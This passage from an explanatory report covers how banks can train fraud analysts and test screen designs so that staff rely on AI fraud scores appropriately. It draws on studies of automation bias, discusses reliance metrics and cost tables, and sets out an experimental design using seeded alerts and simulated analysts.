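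A training course may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), lists the course's topics as what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Physicians randomly assigned to receive suggestions with deliberate, serious errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

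The trial shows that people who have studied how to evaluate a system's answers can still be misled by them. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every physician took it and there was no untrained group for comparison.

Experience only partly protects people against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

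| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A bank's training might also begin with a demonstration that includes only the system's successes. The study can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them. Still, including some failures would give staff a more accurate picture of the system.

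### Practice, feedback and test alerts

The audited past alerts suggested earlier for practice should include some of the system's mistakes, both frauds it scored low and genuine payments it scored high. They should also include alerts it scored correctly, because staff who practiced only on mistakes would learn to disagree with the system every time.

Staff who practice on past alerts can also get immediate feedback, as in the dots experiment, even if the bank originally waited weeks to learn the outcome. After each decision, the screen could show what happened and which piece of evidence might have settled the case.

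The feedback should cover the analyst's checks as well as the outcome. If an analyst releases the 02:10 payment without opening the file and the payment turns out to be genuine, a green tick alone would reward a lucky guess.

Banks can also put test alerts with known answers, sometimes called seeded alerts, into the normal queue. These show how staff work under ordinary time pressure, which a training session can't. The bank can copy an old case, change the names and remove any link to a real account, so that a wrong decision can't affect a customer or end up in a report to the authorities. Staff should know that the bank uses test alerts, but not which ones they are.

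A few test alerts can't measure one analyst's skill. At 18 alerts a day, an analyst sees about 1,170 in a 13-week quarter. If one in 45 is a test, the analyst sees 26 tests. If the system is wrong on 13 of those and the analyst catches about half of its mistakes, the margin of error for that catch rate is about 27 percentage points either way. The bank could pool the results to find weaknesses across the team and use individual cases for coaching, but it shouldn't base anyone's pay on their test results.

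### What do staff risk by disagreeing?

An analyst may read the score correctly and still follow it because that is safer for the analyst. A survey published in 2024 gives some evidence of this pressure in anti-money-laundering work. The researchers posted five single-question polls in LinkedIn groups, and 1,497 specialists from 109 countries answered at least one. The researchers also interviewed nine specialists with an average of 13 years' experience.

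In one poll, 54% of 344 respondents said that their organisation's policy had the most influence on the quality of a risk assessment. In another poll of 477 people, 47% said that compliance with regulations best showed that they had judged a transaction's risk correctly, and 40% chose compliance with internal policy. Few chose any of the other options, which included previous decisions.

These answers don't prove that specialists defer too much, because a good policy should influence decisions. The respondents were also volunteers choosing from short lists. The evidence of fear comes mainly from the interviews. One specialist said it was safer to report a doubtful transaction, even one with no direct link to money laundering, than to have to answer to the regulator. Another always wrote a note explaining the checks behind a decision not to report.

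Better confidence figures may change little under such conditions. Suppose a screen correctly shows that an alert has a 2% chance of being money laundering. An analyst who could face disciplinary action for wrongly closing the alert, but no penalty for escalating it needlessly, will probably escalate it. The bank would take this as distrust of the display, although the analyst may believe the figure completely.

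Managers can reduce this pressure by reviewing needless escalations as well as missed crimes, and by judging each decision on the evidence available at the time. They can also ask analysts for one sentence of evidence whether they agree or disagree with the system, so that both choices require the same paperwork. This would take time, so the test described below should include it.

The law gives banks some duties here but little detail on how to meet them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and override or stop them. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A payment-fraud score may therefore not be subject to these duties, although a bank would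 have to check other uses, such as face recognition, separately. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, particularly when the effects are significant. As Vicente and Matute point out, current legislation doesn't define what adequate human supervision involves or what skills it requires.

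### How should a bank measure reliance?

To test whether its training or display works, a bank has to decide what to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on this. One useful approach is to compare a person's decisions before and after seeing the system's advice. The informative cases are those where the person and the system disagree at first.

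| First decision | System's advice | Final decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The analyst correctly kept the first decision |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The analyst correctly switched |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

This table gives two measures. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which analysts kept their first decision when it was right and the system was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which they switched to the system's answer when their first decision was wrong and the system was right.

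Suppose a bank compares two displays on 140 such disagreements. The analysts' first judgment was right in 60 of them, and the system was right in the other 80.

| | Display A | Display B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly switched, out of 60 | 18 | 6 |
| Wrongly held out, out of 80 | 24 | 48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 42 ÷ 60 = 70% | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | 56 ÷ 80 = 70% | 32 ÷ 80 = 40% |
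| Correct final decisions, out of 140 | 98 (70%) | 86 (61%) |

Display B reduces over-reliance from 30% to 10%, so a bank that measured only over-reliance would choose it. But B also raises under-reliance from 30% to 60% and leads to 12 fewer correct decisions. Under-reliance is easy to overlook. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

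Display A is not necessarily the better choice, because the two kinds of mistake may cost different amounts. The earlier figures were £100 for stopping an honest payment and £2,400 for missing a fraud.

| Type of disagreement | Cost of mistakes with A | Cost of mistakes with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system says "fraud" and the analyst first says "genuine" | 18 × £100 + 24 × £2,400 = £59,400 | 6 × £100 + 48 × £2,400 = £115,800 |
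| The system says "genuine" and the analyst first says "fraud" | 18 × £2,400 + 24 × £100 = £45,600 | 6 × £2,400 + 48 × £100 = £19,200 |

If all the disagreements were the kind in the top row, Display B would cost nearly twice as much as Display A. If they were all the kind in the bottom row, B would cost less than half as much as A, despite producing fewer correct decisions. The bank therefore needs to record which kind each disagreement was.

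Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a measure based on the same idea of loss:

T = |G − g|

Here G is the total reward from the best possible decisions, g is the reward from the decisions people actually made, and T is the amount lost. The costs in the table are values of T in pounds. The measure is simple, but it treats every loss as a failure of trust, even when neither the analyst nor the system had the right answer.

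Definitions of over-reliance also vary, so a supplier's claim of "10% over-reliance" means little without the definition. The older approach counts every wrong final decision that matches wrong advice, even if the analyst had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Suppose there were 20 more cases in which the analyst made the same mistake as the system before seeing its advice, then kept that answer. Over-reliance would then be 38 out of 80 cases (48%) with Display A and 26 out of 80 (33%) with Display B, instead of 30% and 10%.

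Asking analysts to decide before they see the score can also change the behaviour the bank wants to observe, because it is itself a think-first step. In the review, 20 of the 22 studies did this. If the bank's real screen shows the score immediately, the main test should do the same and compare final decisions. The bank can ask for first decisions on a separate sample to find out why one display did better.

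### A test that a bank could run

The main test needs at least four screens, so that the bank can tell what each addition contributes.

| Screen | What the analyst sees for the 02:10 payment |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Data only | The payment record and the customer's file |
| 2. Score | The same data, and "870 out of 1,000" |
| 3. Score with confidence | The same data and score, and "40 of 100 past payments with similar scores were fraud" |
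| 4. Score with explanation | The same data and score, and "The payee and device are new to this customer" |

The bank should compare the confidence and explanation screens with the score alone, as in the fraud experiments. If it plans to show confidence and an explanation together, it needs a fifth screen to test that combination. Testing a placebo explanation, like the ones in the 2022 fraud experiment, would show whether the content of the reasons matters.

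The bank should draw past alerts at random from its review band, so that staff see the proportion of fraud they normally face, which is about 16% in the running example. It should then assign the alerts to screens at random. Otherwise, one screen might look better because it got easier cases.

To avoid the order effects that clouded the earlier fraud experiments, the bank can split its analysts at random into four groups and rotate the screens:

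| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Data only | Score | Explanation | Confidence |
| B | Score | Confidence | Data only | Explanation |
| C | Confidence | Explanation | Score | Data only |
| D | Explanation | Data only | Confidence | Score |

Each screen appears once in each week and comes immediately after every other screen once. Even with this rotation, an analyst who learns from the confidence screen that 870 means a 40% chance of fraud will remember it when only the score is visible. A bank with enough analysts could avoid this by giving each of them one screen for the whole test.

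The test needs more alerts than most banks would expect. Suppose analysts catch 50% of fraud with the score alone, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. By the usual formula, it needs about 385 frauds per screen. At a fraud rate of 16%, that is about 2,400 alerts per screen, or 9,600 for four screens. Twelve analysts would review 800 each, which would take each of them about 13 hours at a minute per alert. A money-laundering unit that spends 20 minutes per alert would need 3,200 hours in total, so it might only be able to test for large effects. Both teams would need somewhat more alerts than this because analysts differ in skill.

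For every alert, the bank should record the decision, the time it took, whether the analyst opened the relevant evidence and whether they escalated the alert. A senior colleague should decide each escalated case, because assuming that the colleague is always right would make any display that produces many escalations look better than it is. The bank can then calculate the cost of mistakes with its own weights, as the percent dollar regret measure did for the online shop, and add the cost of staff time.

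The time that explanations add may matter less than it seems. In the 2022 experiment, SHAP explanations added about 16 seconds per payment. At the earlier wage of £2 for five minutes, this costs about £107 per 1,000 payments, so preventing a single £2,400 fraud would cover the cost many times over. The calculation changes if the team is already at full capacity, because staff would then have to leave some alerts unopened.

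Before it sees any results, the bank should write down its main measure and its rule for choosing a screen. With four screens and half a dozen measures, one screen will probably look good on at least one measure by chance.

Past alerts are safe to use because no customer is affected, but analysts may take more or less care when nothing is at stake. The bank should therefore test the best screen in a smaller trial on live alerts, again with random assignment. Missing outcomes could make a screen look better than it is if it leads analysts to block more payments, so the bank should audit the same share of decisions from each screen. The trial should also run long enough for the novelty to wear off, since Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time.

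### Can simulated analysts replace real ones?

Thousands of reviews are expensive, so some researchers first test explanations on software. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for the 2022 experiment with three fraud analysts. For each type of explanation, they trained a model on 1,000 payments to predict fraud from the information an analyst would see, then tested it on 500 more. The table shows the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as percent dollar regret.

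| Information available | Simulated analyst | Real analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and score | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

In the simulation, as in the real experiment, no explanation reliably improved on the score alone. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. With only 500 test payments for each comparison, the simulation could easily have missed a real difference, and a method too imprecise to detect differences will always match an experiment that showed none.

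The simulated analysts were also poor at predicting individual decisions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.68 and 0.73 at ranking payments by how likely the real analysts were to call them fraud. The original fraud score did about as well (0.70 to 0.73), although nobody had designed it to imitate an analyst.

A simulation can still show which displays leave out useful information, so a bank could drop a weak design before asking staff to test it. When Martin and colleagues removed the payment data and kept only the score and explanation, the loss rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME but hardly changed with TreeInterpreter.

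The simulation measures how much information a display contains, but a real analyst also has to notice that information, understand it and have time to use it. Software trained on payment data can't show whether a persuasive paragraph would stop an analyst from opening the customer's file, or whether fear of a reprimand would outweigh a 2% risk. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that simulations don't replace studies with real users.
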